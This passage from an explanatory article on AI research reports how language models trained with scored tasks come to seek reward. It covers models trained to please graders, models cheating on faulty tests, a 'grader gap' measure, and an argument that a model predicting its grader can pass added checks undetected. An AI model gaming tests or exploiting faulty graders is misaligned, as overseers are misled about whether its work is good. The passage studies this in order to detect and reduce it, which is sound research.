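Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. The grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b but changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also considered the weaker cheat. Practice at exploiting faulty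 scores can apparently strengthen a model's broader tendency to try to please the grader.

In these results, reward-seeking grew over one training run of a model that OpenAI had not yet given any safety training. They do not show that the variety of environments caused the growth, because every version came from the same run and the researchers did not compare narrow training with broad training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence against the o3 result, but it suggests that scored training does not always increase reward-seeking.

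A developer could test the prediction about variety by training copies of one model in 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total number of attempts, and comparing their grader gaps. A second set of copies could train in the same environments after the known faults in the tests were repaired. If the gap grew with variety only when the tests were faulty, developers could safely train models in a wider variety of environments by improving the tests.

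### What this means for adding environments

The formula for the habit's growth gives some reason to expect that accurate grading would help. Growth depends on s − l, the advantage of thinking about the grader, and both kinds of grading error increase it. If a test accepts bad work, a model is rewarded for finding what the test misses. It can also be rewarded for guessing what the test's author had in mind, as GPT-5.2 did with Django, when a test requires a function name that the task doesn't mention. With a perfect grader, work passes exactly when it is good, so much of the advantage disappears. Some might remain, since thinking about what will be checked can also help a model avoid careless mistakes.

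Adding environments without checking them could therefore widen the range of tasks a model trains on but make its scores less accurate. At least 16% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified have faulty tests. At that rate, a collection of 10,000 tasks would contain 1,600 with faulty tests. Six half-hour reviews at $100 an hour would add $300 to the cost of each task. That would more than double the price of a $200 task, but it is an eighth of the $2,400 that Mechanize estimates for the computing power to train on it.

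Careful review would mostly find faults that reviewers know to look for. It would not remove reward-seeking that a model had already learned, and more training might not either. Højmark and colleagues argue that the usual fix for a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add situations in which that goal scores badly. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward will score well in the new situations too, so its score won't distinguish it from a model that does the work for the right reasons.
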